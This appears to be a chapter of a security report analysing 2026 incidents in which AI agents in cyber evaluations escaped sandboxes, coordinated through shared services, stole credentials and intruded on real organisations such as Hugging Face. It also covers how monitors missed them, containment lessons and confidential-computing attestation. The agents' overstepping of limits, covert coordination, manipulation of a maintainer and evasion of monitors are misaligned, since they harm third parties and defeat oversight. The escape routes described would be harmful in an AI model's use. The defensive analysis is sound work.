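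Under Lampson's transitivity rule, the mirror had to be either trusted or confined. It could reach the internet, so it was not confined, and OpenAI had to trust it to make outside requests only to fetch packages. The trusted base therefore included a large commercial product built mainly for the convenience of software developers.

A test of whether a container can connect directly to an outside address would have missed the problem. An operator also has to list every service the container can reach, then every address those services can reach, and so on until the list stops growing. In OpenAI's cluster this would have taken two steps, from the container to the mirror and from the mirror to the internet. Most companies that run agents on Kubernetes have similar services, including package mirrors, log collectors, image registries and the gateways that handle tool calls.

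OpenAI provided the central web cache so that some workloads could read web content, but it was also a second exit. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used the cache to create a repository on Hugging Face, with user credentials they had found exposed online. A service that lets an agent read the web may also let it publish there, unless the operator restricts the types of request the service will pass on.

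A route out of the sandbox also puts the data inside it at risk. In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, 2026). In 53 known instances, they had posted images from users to image-hosting sites at unlisted addresses. OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about its agents' behaviour and was reviewing past runs month by month, backwards from July. A threat model for a test environment should therefore list the environment's data as an asset, even if the sandbox is meant to protect the outside world.

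OpenAI now bars its high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access, which is close to Lampson's wording. It makes an exception for a cached internet service that some workflows need. That service is in the same position as the mirror was, so its safety depends on how well OpenAI has restricted it.

### Separate runs, one place to write

OpenAI meant the agents in these evaluations to work alone, and each had its own container. The containers kept the agents out of each other's memory and files, but all of them could still leave messages on a shared server.

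Cilium's threat model considers eight attackers one at a time, and many threat models do the same. This works if the attackers have no way to cooperate. In July, any agent that read the board could use what another agent had posted there, such as a Hugging Face credential it would never have found itself, so the security of the whole group of runs depended on its most successful agent.

Agents with hopeless tasks had the most reason to look for help. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. These are correlations, but they fit the events of May, when the first notes also came from agents that lacked something they needed.

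Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested the first step of the incident offline. They ran 70 agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers and left half of them without a decryption key they needed. A configuration file listed a shared message board, and no rule prohibited its use. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for one, the first about a minute into the run. In a matched run, the same line of the file listed a read-only mirror instead. The board was still running, but none of the 70 agents posted.

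Another run of the replication added a rule against messaging other workers, and 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That run also included a sentence about scoring that the first run lacked, so the result doesn't show that the rule increased posting. It does show that an instruction can fail badly as a control. The board was easier to find in the replication than at OpenAI, where agents had to invent one using a package service. No agent in the replication ever obtained its key.

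Wang and colleagues advise builders of test environments to keep shared services out of the sandbox. This is the safest option, and OpenAI eventually chose it for the mirror. An operator whose agents need packages could preinstall them in container images, or give each run a read-only copy of the mirror that is deleted when the run ends. A separate credential for each run would not by itself prevent agents from writing messages, but it would show investigators which run wrote each one.

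A disposable copy would also have prevented a later problem. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the mirror, and used them to regain administrator access. An agent's container can be clean when it starts and still give the agent access to everything previous agents stored in a shared service.

### The warnings and the time it took to act

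In late May an internal team at OpenAI observed both the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June responders worked out that agents were using the mirror as an improvised message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents had gained administrator control of the mirror the day before, and they kept it for another eight days.

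OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the compromise on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Some of their colleagues did know, so the failure was at least partly poor communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The decision of 27 June is easier to understand given that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about hacking is not surprising during the test. But the location should have stood out, because an agent may need to scan its assigned target but has no reason to scan the cluster that runs the test. If an operator lists the permitted targets before a test starts, any attack outside them can be a reason to stop, and nobody on call has to guess whether the behaviour is normal.

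On 5 July the responders treated the problem as a server break-in. They removed the intruder's access, repaired the flaw and put the server back into service. This procedure is reasonable when the intruder is outside, but an evaluation had caused this break-in. OpenAI restarted the same kind of evaluation, and agents went back to looking for a way out. By September, OpenAI had acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion primarily as a security issue and had since traced it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

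The events of 19 July show what agents can do when the response to an alert is delayed. At 12:03 UTC, an alert flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the mirror. By 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys. At 15:59, they took control of the machine underneath the mirror's container. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

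Under a rule OpenAI has since introduced, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Even if both steps had taken the full 30 minutes, a pause on 19 July would have come at 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets. But the deadline applies to alerts from monitors that read a model's reasoning, and the alert that day came from a conventional security tool. Responders also have to know which run to pause. OpenAI is building a tool that can stop evaluations by type, agent or task.

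Under the new rule, a run can continue past the deadline only if someone has shown that it is safe. The rule would have stopped the June run, which continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. It will also stop some harmless experiments, and a research company will lose time and computing power as a result. Pausing an operations agent is a harder choice, since doing so during an outage might make the outage longer.

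OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so testing them on the same incident favours them. The alert of 27 June arrived two weeks before the breach, and an earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had decided to stop the run.

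All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on a weekend, and Hugging Face's disclosure also describes agents moving through its clusters over a weekend. OpenAI doesn't say whether staffing played a part. Hugging Face has changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Supporting software and independent controls

The agents exploited several previously unreported flaws in Artifactory. According to Willison (2026), JFrog's release notes for the corrected version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. No customer could have installed a fix for these in advance. A threat model can still cover the possibility of unknown flaws in supporting services and what an agent could reach by exploiting them.

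Unknown flaws explain only part of what happened. The first message board did not depend on one, the credentials for Hugging Face were already public, and the Linux kernel flaw that agents used to take over a machine on 19 July was recent but publicly known. A company that concentrated on undiscovered vulnerabilities would miss several easier fixes.

OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack, and that these controls must be independent of one another.

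Suppose that a login check, a limit on what agents can store and a filter on outside requests each fail in 1 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, all three fail together in one attack in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if all three run on the same server, and 1 per cent of attacks take over that server, they all fail in about one attack in a hundred, or 10,000 times as often. Moving the filter to a separate machine lowers the chance to about one in 10,000, because an attacker who takes over the server still has to defeat the filter.

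These figures are invented, and they probably overstate the defender's chances because they treat each attack as a random draw, whereas an agent can study a control and keep trying until something works. But they show why counting controls is misleading. After the repair of 6 July, the mirror had tighter access, blocked paths and restrictions on requests, all around or within one product. When agents found another flaw in that product, they could get past these protections.

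Prevention and detection can also depend on the same component. On 19 July, agents read master keys for the mirror and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, which was supposed to notice attacks on the mirror, from the same store. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used the sensor credentials. Keeping the keys and the credentials in separate accounts would be a simple improvement, for the same reason that PocketOS needed its backups outside the volume they protected.

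The large number of runs was a separate source of risk.

A small chance of escape per run can become a large one over many runs. Suppose that each run has a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping, independently of the others. A single run will almost certainly not escape. Over 1,200 runs, the chance that none escapes is 0.999 to the power of 1,200, or about 30 per cent, so the chance of at least one escape is about 70 per cent. Over 10,000 runs, it is above 99.99 per cent. To keep the total risk for 1,200 runs below 1 per cent, the chance per run would have to be under about one in 120,000.

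Real runs are not independent, which can lower or raise the risk. If every agent would find a flaw that exists, 1,200 runs are hardly more likely to produce an escape than one run. But a shared message board can spread one agent's success to hundreds of others, which makes an escape much more damaging. The operator would learn little about either possibility from a safety test of a few dozen runs. The operator's threat model needs to include the number of planned runs and what happens to the other runs if one agent escapes.

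### Hugging Face's worker and the forensic model

Hugging Face processes datasets that strangers upload, so any dataset could be an attack. Its workers had two weaknesses that allowed a dataset to run code. Once the agents controlled a worker, they collected cloud and cluster credentials and used them to move to other systems. Closing the two weaknesses was the urgent repair. Limiting what a worker's credentials permit would also reduce the damage from weaknesses that haven't been found yet.

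To Hugging Face, the attack looked like a conventional one carried out very fast. Its existing threat model could have included a malicious customer or a stolen user credential without mentioning AI. Working out what had happened was harder, because the attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events and some of the activity was a decoy. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline and find the affected credentials. It estimates that this took hours, while the usual methods would have taken days.

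Hugging Face first tried to investigate the intrusion with leading models through commercial services. The forensic work required sending the models large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and the credentials in it inside the company. Its later write-up, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes the investigation done with that model.

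Hugging Face described an asymmetry in which usage policies restricted its own work but not the attacker's. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of open-weight models, notes that the attacking models were in an internal test with reduced safeguards, while the models that refused to help Hugging Face were commercial products. The episode therefore doesn't show that safeguards on commercial products hinder only defenders, since an attacker using those products might have met the same refusals.

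Hugging Face recommended that defenders choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. It did not ask providers to remove their safeguards. The recommendation is good advice for any company that plans to use AI during an incident, because a hosted model might refuse the work or be unreachable during an outage. However, even a self-hosted model is at risk from the attack log, which an adversary wrote and which could contain a prompt injection. The forensic agent should be able to read the log and write a report, but it shouldn't hold credentials for the systems under investigation.

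As a result of the refusals, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders more access to its models' cyber abilities. The newsletter Platformer reported that frustration over the episode led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools.

### OpenAI's lessons for threat models

OpenAI describes the intrusion as the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. It advises other organisations to stop assuming that skilled attackers need continuous human direction, work through an attack one step at a time, or are held back by limited attention and coordination. It expects criminals and other adversaries to use groups of agents deliberately and more skilfully.

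A security team ranking weaknesses may see little risk in a credential left in an old public dataset, a worker with slightly too much access, or an internal server that accepts files without a login. A human attacker might not have the patience to connect them, but hundreds of agents can try many combinations at the same time and tell each other which ones work. Parisel's warning about reviewing permissions one at a time therefore also applies to vulnerabilities.

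OpenAI also recommends testing security rules continuously, because small changes may make a safe cluster unsafe. One such rule might be that no test container can reach the internet. A scheduled script can check the routes that engineers already know about, and OpenAI wants companies to have AI agents try to break the rule as well. These agents could find routes that nobody has listed, but they would be trained to attack and would run inside a production environment. They need the same confinement as the agents in ExploitGym, and OpenAI's experience suggests that this is difficult.

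The report's claim of a "dramatic shift" in what attackers can do is partly justified. Agents found new flaws, worked through the night and shared what they learned. But OpenAI also writes that least privilege, separation between systems and strong authentication are as important as ever, and the events support this claim better. A mirror that agents could only read from, or one with no general internet access, would have blocked the route they took, however capable they were.

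### What the production setup changed

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI compared the simple prompts it normally uses to test research models with the system prompt and harness it uses in its products (a harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs its actions). The product setup could reduce the rate of such compromises by a factor of more than 100.

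This large effect suggests that nobody should use the July evaluations to estimate how often OpenAI's products attack other systems. It also shows that the same model can be much more or less dangerous depending on the software and instructions around it, so a threat model needs to specify the whole configuration.

OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. Its report refers to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the harness for Codex, its coding agent, in another, so it isn't clear whether the finding covers one product or both. The prompt and the harness changed together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. OpenAI also gives no baseline rate. A hundredfold reduction from 50 per cent would leave one run in 200, while the same reduction from a very low rate might leave almost none.

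The number of runs also matters. A hundredfold reduction would lower the invented rate of 0.1 per cent per run to 0.001 per cent. Over 1,200 independent runs, the chance of at least one escape would fall from about 70 per cent to 1.2 per cent. A popular product might quickly complete 100,000 comparable runs, which would raise the chance to about 63 per cent. Most product tasks are nothing like ExploitGym, so the real figure could be far lower, but a lower rate per run doesn't automatically make a large deployment safe.

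A system prompt is also an instruction that an agent can disobey, unlike an enforced limit on its permissions. OpenAI's result shows that instructions can work well on average, but the rule against messaging in Wang and colleagues' experiment mostly failed. Neither experiment tested whether a production prompt would still work after an agent had read persuasive messages from hundreds of other agents. In July, some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was wrong and refused to take part. At least one hesitated, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval.

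OpenAI has another safeguard in Codex, called auto-review, in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. OpenAI later tested it on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This result is encouraging, but leaving a note in the mirror required no elevated permission, so this kind of check might have missed the coordination and caught only the attacks that followed.

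Companies that build agents on OpenAI's models usually write their own prompts and use their own harnesses. The hundredfold figure does not cover those setups, so each company would have to measure its own. Like the agents at Replit and PocketOS, theirs may also start with enough access to do serious damage without escaping from anything.

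## Agents told they were offline: Anthropic's and the UK institute's test incidents

In 2026, some of Anthropic's models reached other companies' systems from test machines that had an open internet connection, although the models' instructions said the machines had none. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to get around network controls before they could attack Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

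On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for models that had reached the internet from environments meant to be sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's production systems. The incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same company.

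All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. Irregular, an outside contractor, built the environments. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in Anthropic's products.

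Designers of these exercises include realistic details on purpose, so a convincing company website doesn't by itself show that a target is real. A model that accepted the prompt's claim that it was offline had reason to treat every system it could reach as part of the exercise. Whether an attack was practice or a real intrusion depended on whether that claim was true, and nobody had checked it.

### How three models reacted to real targets

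Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It couldn't get the flag from the intended target, so it attacked the real company's site and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the system was real in all four runs but never stopped for that reason.

The model's mistake was about permission. Anthropic's researchers later paused one transcript at many points and questioned the model. In 89 per cent of its answers it said that the company was real, and in 75 per cent it said that it was authorised to access the system. When asked who had authorised it, it always admitted that it had no authorisation.

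Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting a fictional employee to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

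An internal research model lost its target when the environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. It searched elsewhere, tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then broke into an unrelated organisation's system. Much later it noticed a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

The research model was the newest of the three, and in July Anthropic said the model's decision to stop was grounds for "cautious optimism". Anthropic's later study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), weakened that conclusion. Researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised its situation, for up to ten actions at a time, and it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays.

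If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions. But the chances may not be independent. If the model accepts an argument for continuing once, it may accept it again, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model could then continue indefinitely. On this evidence, an operator can't count on an agent to stop itself.

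### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had acted on false information. In September it withdrew that judgement, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system. Researchers showed each tool result from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79 per cent of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. It could interpret the evidence correctly, but the context of the task biased its interpretation.

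Another experiment added signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model still acted outside the sandbox in about 45 per cent of replays, about as often as before. When researchers instead inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22 per cent of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

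A threat model can best define an agent's "belief" by what the agent writes about its situation and whether its actions change when what it writes changes. By this definition, Mythos 5's stated belief had surprisingly little influence on its actions. Correcting what an agent believes about its situation may therefore not change its behaviour.

Anthropic did not find a single cause. It notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

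### The incident that the first search missed

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its July search had missed. One of these runs, from January 2026, was a fourth incident and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

This model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness blocked the command, and seven later attempts to give up also failed. It eventually gained administrator access to an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information. It assumed that the machine belonged to the exercise, but never described its environment as simulated.

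A reliable way to give up might have prevented this. When researchers gave the research model an exit command and promised not to penalise it for exiting, it abandoned the task in every replay that began when its target disappeared. An exit command is easy to provide, but it has to be tested.

The July search covered runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. That was a poor way to choose them, because the incidents had happened where people were wrong about internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public network addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2 per cent) that were flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. It is much better evidence, although it could still miss a run whose transcript contained no such signs.

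An agent's reasoning can also mislead a model that reviews its transcripts. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning hidden, it flagged about half. But hiding the reasoning also made the monitor miss the research model's incident, which it had caught with the reasoning visible only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. Reviewers should therefore run such a monitor both with and without the agent's reasoning.

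Network logs are better evidence of whether an agent went online, because the agent doesn't write them. If an environment is supposed to be offline, a single successful connection to a public address justifies stopping the run.

Even a complete search of old logs comes too late to protect the people affected. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. The January model had used a route to the internet that the research model later found. If someone had noticed the January run at the time, Irregular could have closed that route months earlier.

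### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in the same month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI, unlike Anthropic, had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. The institute wanted to measure what the models could do under realistic conditions, so it also turned off their cyber classifiers.

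UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes one evaluation of 122 runs, in which seven models tried to solve challenges on two practice networks. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They later identified 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

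In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's human maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

The institute had given agents internet access so that they could download tools. It did not expect them to use it against people, and hadn't told them not to. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to think that the task had no solution within its scope. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the information they needed.

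One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and later agents reused its accounts. GitHub thus served the same role as OpenAI's package mirror, but it was outside the institute's network, so wiping the test machines would not have erased the messages.

The institute is adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and it now requires a specific justification before it gives a test access to the internet. It will also check that the intended route to a solution works.

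### Telling the model that its target is real

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack to test whether better information would have stopped it. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, a step called compaction. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real.

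They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, ranging from zero to 16 clarifications. Another AI system generated the tool results, so nothing the model did could affect anyone.

The clarifications didn't reduce the attack rate. Even with all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. But when the researchers asked the model directly about the attack, it took only about four clarifications for it to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

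The researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the summary with all 16 clarifications. Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 31 per cent.

The replays began in the middle of an attack, so they tested whether the model would stop, which may be harder than never starting. Järviniemi and colleagues also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. An operator would normally put a prohibition in the system prompt or the user's request, where it might influence the model more than it would in a summary.

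Anthropic's explicit line about the public internet worked better, perhaps because it appeared in the latest tool result rather than in a long summary. The two tasks also differed, so this comparison isn't enough to establish why.

### Four combinations of belief and fact

In the table below, "confined" means that an agent's actions cannot affect anyone outside the exercise. An agent might know it is online and still think it is confined, as Mythos 5 did when it described the maintainer as simulated.

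| What the agent believes | What is true | Example | What the threat model must require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confined | Confined | A capture-the-flag test that works as designed | Someone checks the confinement from outside, and it holds even if the agent changes its mind |
| Confined | Not confined | Mythos 5 in both incidents | The network blocks unlisted destinations, and an unexpected connection stops the run without any help from the agent |
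| Not confined | Confined | Replays in which models treated simulated services as real | The boundary withstands deliberate attempts to cause harm, and reviewers treat each attempt as serious |
| Not confined | Not confined | Opus 4.7 after it recognised the real company; most agents in production | Permissions limit the agent to authorised targets, and a person approves actions that nobody can undo |

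An agent's actual network access determines what harm is possible, and its belief about that access affects how likely it is to attempt something harmful. An operator can verify the access but can't observe the belief directly, and the belief may change during a run. The research model thought it was confined for most of its run and then recognised a real company. Network controls should therefore be strong enough whether the agent believes it is offline or online.

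When both the agent and the operator know that the agent is confined, a test provides little evidence of how it would treat real people, because the agent might attack freely knowing that nobody can be hurt. However, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said the same thing while attacking a real person, so the statement does little to excuse bad behaviour.

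Attackers could also manipulate an agent's belief about whether its target is real. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, the research model's rate of stopping fell from 5.5 per cent to zero. Someone who wanted an agent to attack a real system might need only convincing signs that the system was part of an exercise, without planting an instruction. The experiment wasn't designed to test such an attack, but a threat model for a security-testing agent should include it.

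### Is a statement in the instructions a control?

Telling an agent "you have no internet access" in a prompt does not disconnect it. The agents in the Replit and PocketOS incidents failed to follow an instruction, but a false statement of fact can mislead even an agent that follows its instructions perfectly. Anthropic's prompt may have been worse than saying nothing, since it gave the models a reason to think real companies were simulated parts of the test.

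UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) takes a similar position: test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". By this standard, nothing written in a prompt counts as containment.

Accurate instructions can still make an attack much less likely, as several of the replays show.

| Model | Text that researchers added | Replays that continued without it | Replays that continued with it |
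|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
| Mythos 5, PyPI incident | A reminder of the permitted targets, just before the next action | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5, PyPI incident | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
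| Mythos 5, UK AISI incident | A DO NOT ATTACK section in the summary | 100% | 12% |

The experiments used different definitions of "continuing", so the rates are comparable only within a row. Most of Opus 4.7's continued activity after the notice was reading, such as browsing public pages.

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof of that made little difference. It needed to be told that it had no permission. A prompt for a security test should therefore list the permitted targets, which none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did.

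The results for Mythos 5 are less reassuring. Its PyPI run lasted 1,881 actions, and a reminder lost much of its effect after three turns. A harness could repeat the reminder before every action, but the replays don't show whether it would still work after hundreds of repetitions. About 12 per cent of agents in the same position might carry on despite a direct prohibition.

Training can help too. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a set of exercises designed to teach respect for boundaries and one without, and released the one without. Staff found that version more usable, and although its alignment scores were slightly worse, the difference was within normal variation. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8, compared with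 4.1 for the released model.

Newer models also did better in simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 invented scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The later Anthropic models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried in 1 per cent or less, and Opus 5.5 never did.

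This improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the later Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, and they might behave worse in a situation they take to be real. Anthropic's own simulation, which counted a wider range of harmful actions and was designed to provoke them, recorded rates of 31 per cent for Opus 5, 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 82 per cent for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did worst in both studies, but their figures for the newer models differ too much for an operator to use either set as failure rates.

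Operators should therefore use accurate instructions and better-trained models to reduce attempts, and rely on network controls to stop the rest. Anthropic thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

### Dividing responsibility between a laboratory and a contractor

Anthropic wrote the statement that the agents were offline, but the network Irregular built gave them internet access. Anthropic says neither company knew about the fault until the July review. It lists several checks that could have caught the problem, including testing every internet path before the evaluations and monitoring the runs live. It also says both companies could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

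The contractor controls the network, so it is in the best position to show that the network is closed. The laboratory knows what its model can do and which safeguards it has turned off, so it should set the containment standard and verify that the contractor meets it before handing over the model. As at OpenAI, a test from the agent's own machine would have missed an indirect route to the internet, which in the research model's case ran through its target machines.

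All four incidents happened in the same contractor's environments and involved four different models. A fault in a contractor's standard setup can affect every model a laboratory sends there, and possibly its competitors' models too.

Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, and it has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Taking full responsibility is a good approach, but the contract still needs to name one party for each task. If both companies are responsible for checking the network, each may assume the other has done it. The contract should also say who watches the runs, who can stop them and who contacts anyone the agent harms.

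The UK institute, as the evaluator, ran the environment and decided to open it to the internet. UK AISI admits that it did not revisit this decision quickly enough as models became more capable. An outside evaluator also depends on the laboratory for information about the model, including incidents elsewhere. Anthropic had identified the PyPI incident by 24 July, and the same model's unsanctioned actions at the institute began on 25 July. A warning could have helped only if it had arrived within hours, so agreements with outside testers should require laboratories to report incidents that quickly.

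## Agents on attested hardware: when the cloud operator or the model is not trusted

The designs described so far assume an honest cloud provider. In an ordinary cloud, software called a hypervisor divides each physical machine into virtual machines and can read and change the memory of each one. A dishonest administrator, or an outsider who has broken into the hypervisor, could copy an agent's credentials, its conversations and its model's weights. A gateway or a service mesh can't prevent this, because it runs on the same machines.

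*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that tries to remove the need to trust the cloud operator. It assumes an adversary who controls the hypervisor, the host operating system, the network, the storage and the scheduler. Omega trusts its own runtime software and the protection hardware in the processor and the GPU. It treats agents, models and prompts as untrusted until it has measured them, and then assumes that they behave according to their measurements. Physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing and similar signals) and denial of service are out of scope.

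### Confidential virtual machines and attestation

Omega runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never receives. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, in which a separate security processor on the chip creates the key. Data is readable inside the chip, which encrypts it before sending it to main memory. The hypervisor could still try to swap encrypted pages or restore old ones, so the hardware also tracks which page belongs to which virtual machine and detects the change.

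The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs and can switch it off. An attacker who controls the hypervisor and only wants to stop an operations agent during an outage can therefore do so.

Encryption is little use to customers who can't tell whether the provider started the right software. Attestation gives them evidence. In Omega it has six steps:

1. Before the virtual machine starts, the security processor computes a hash of its initial contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes.
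2. A small monitor starts first. As further components load, the system measures each one, and the boot stops if a measurement differs from the expected value.
3. The user sends Omega a random number.
4. Omega creates a new pair of cryptographic keys and requests a report from the security processor. The report contains the initial hash, the random number, and hashes of the new public key and the GPU's own attestation report.
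5. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from a secret inside the chip.
6. The user checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurements with known good values. If everything matches, the user and Omega set up an encrypted channel with the new keys, and the user sends the confidential data.

The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report. The report must include the public key because the operator could otherwise forward a genuine report and substitute its own key.

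Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with an automated prover, against an attacker who can read, change and drop any network message. They proved that a user whose checks succeed has a secret channel to a genuine Omega instance, and that a task's result came from the requested agent, model and policy. The proof assumes the hardware's reports are sound.

### What the operator can still reach

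That assumption has already failed on one generation of processors. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the signing secret from AMD's first SEV-SNP chips using software alone. Anyone with that secret can forge a valid report for any firmware version. The attack requires full control of the host machine, which this threat model gives the cloud operator. Bodea and colleagues tested Omega on a later generation, where Shen and Qin demonstrated no such attack. A customer should still check which generation a report comes from, because a valid signature from an affected chip is weak evidence that the report is genuine.

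Attackers can also exploit physical access to a server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone inserts a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. Both work because the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. The paper notes that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, but the cloud operator employs the guards. As Asad and colleagues acknowledge, the threat model trusts a cloud company to host the hardware while distrusting the same company to run the hypervisor. Omega therefore removes the operator's software and remote administrators from the trusted base, but not the people who can open a running server.

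The customer also has to trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and key management. Asad and colleagues write that SEV-SNP "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". This is probably a good trade for most companies, but a flaw at AMD could affect all of them at once.

### Why one confidential machine per agent falls short

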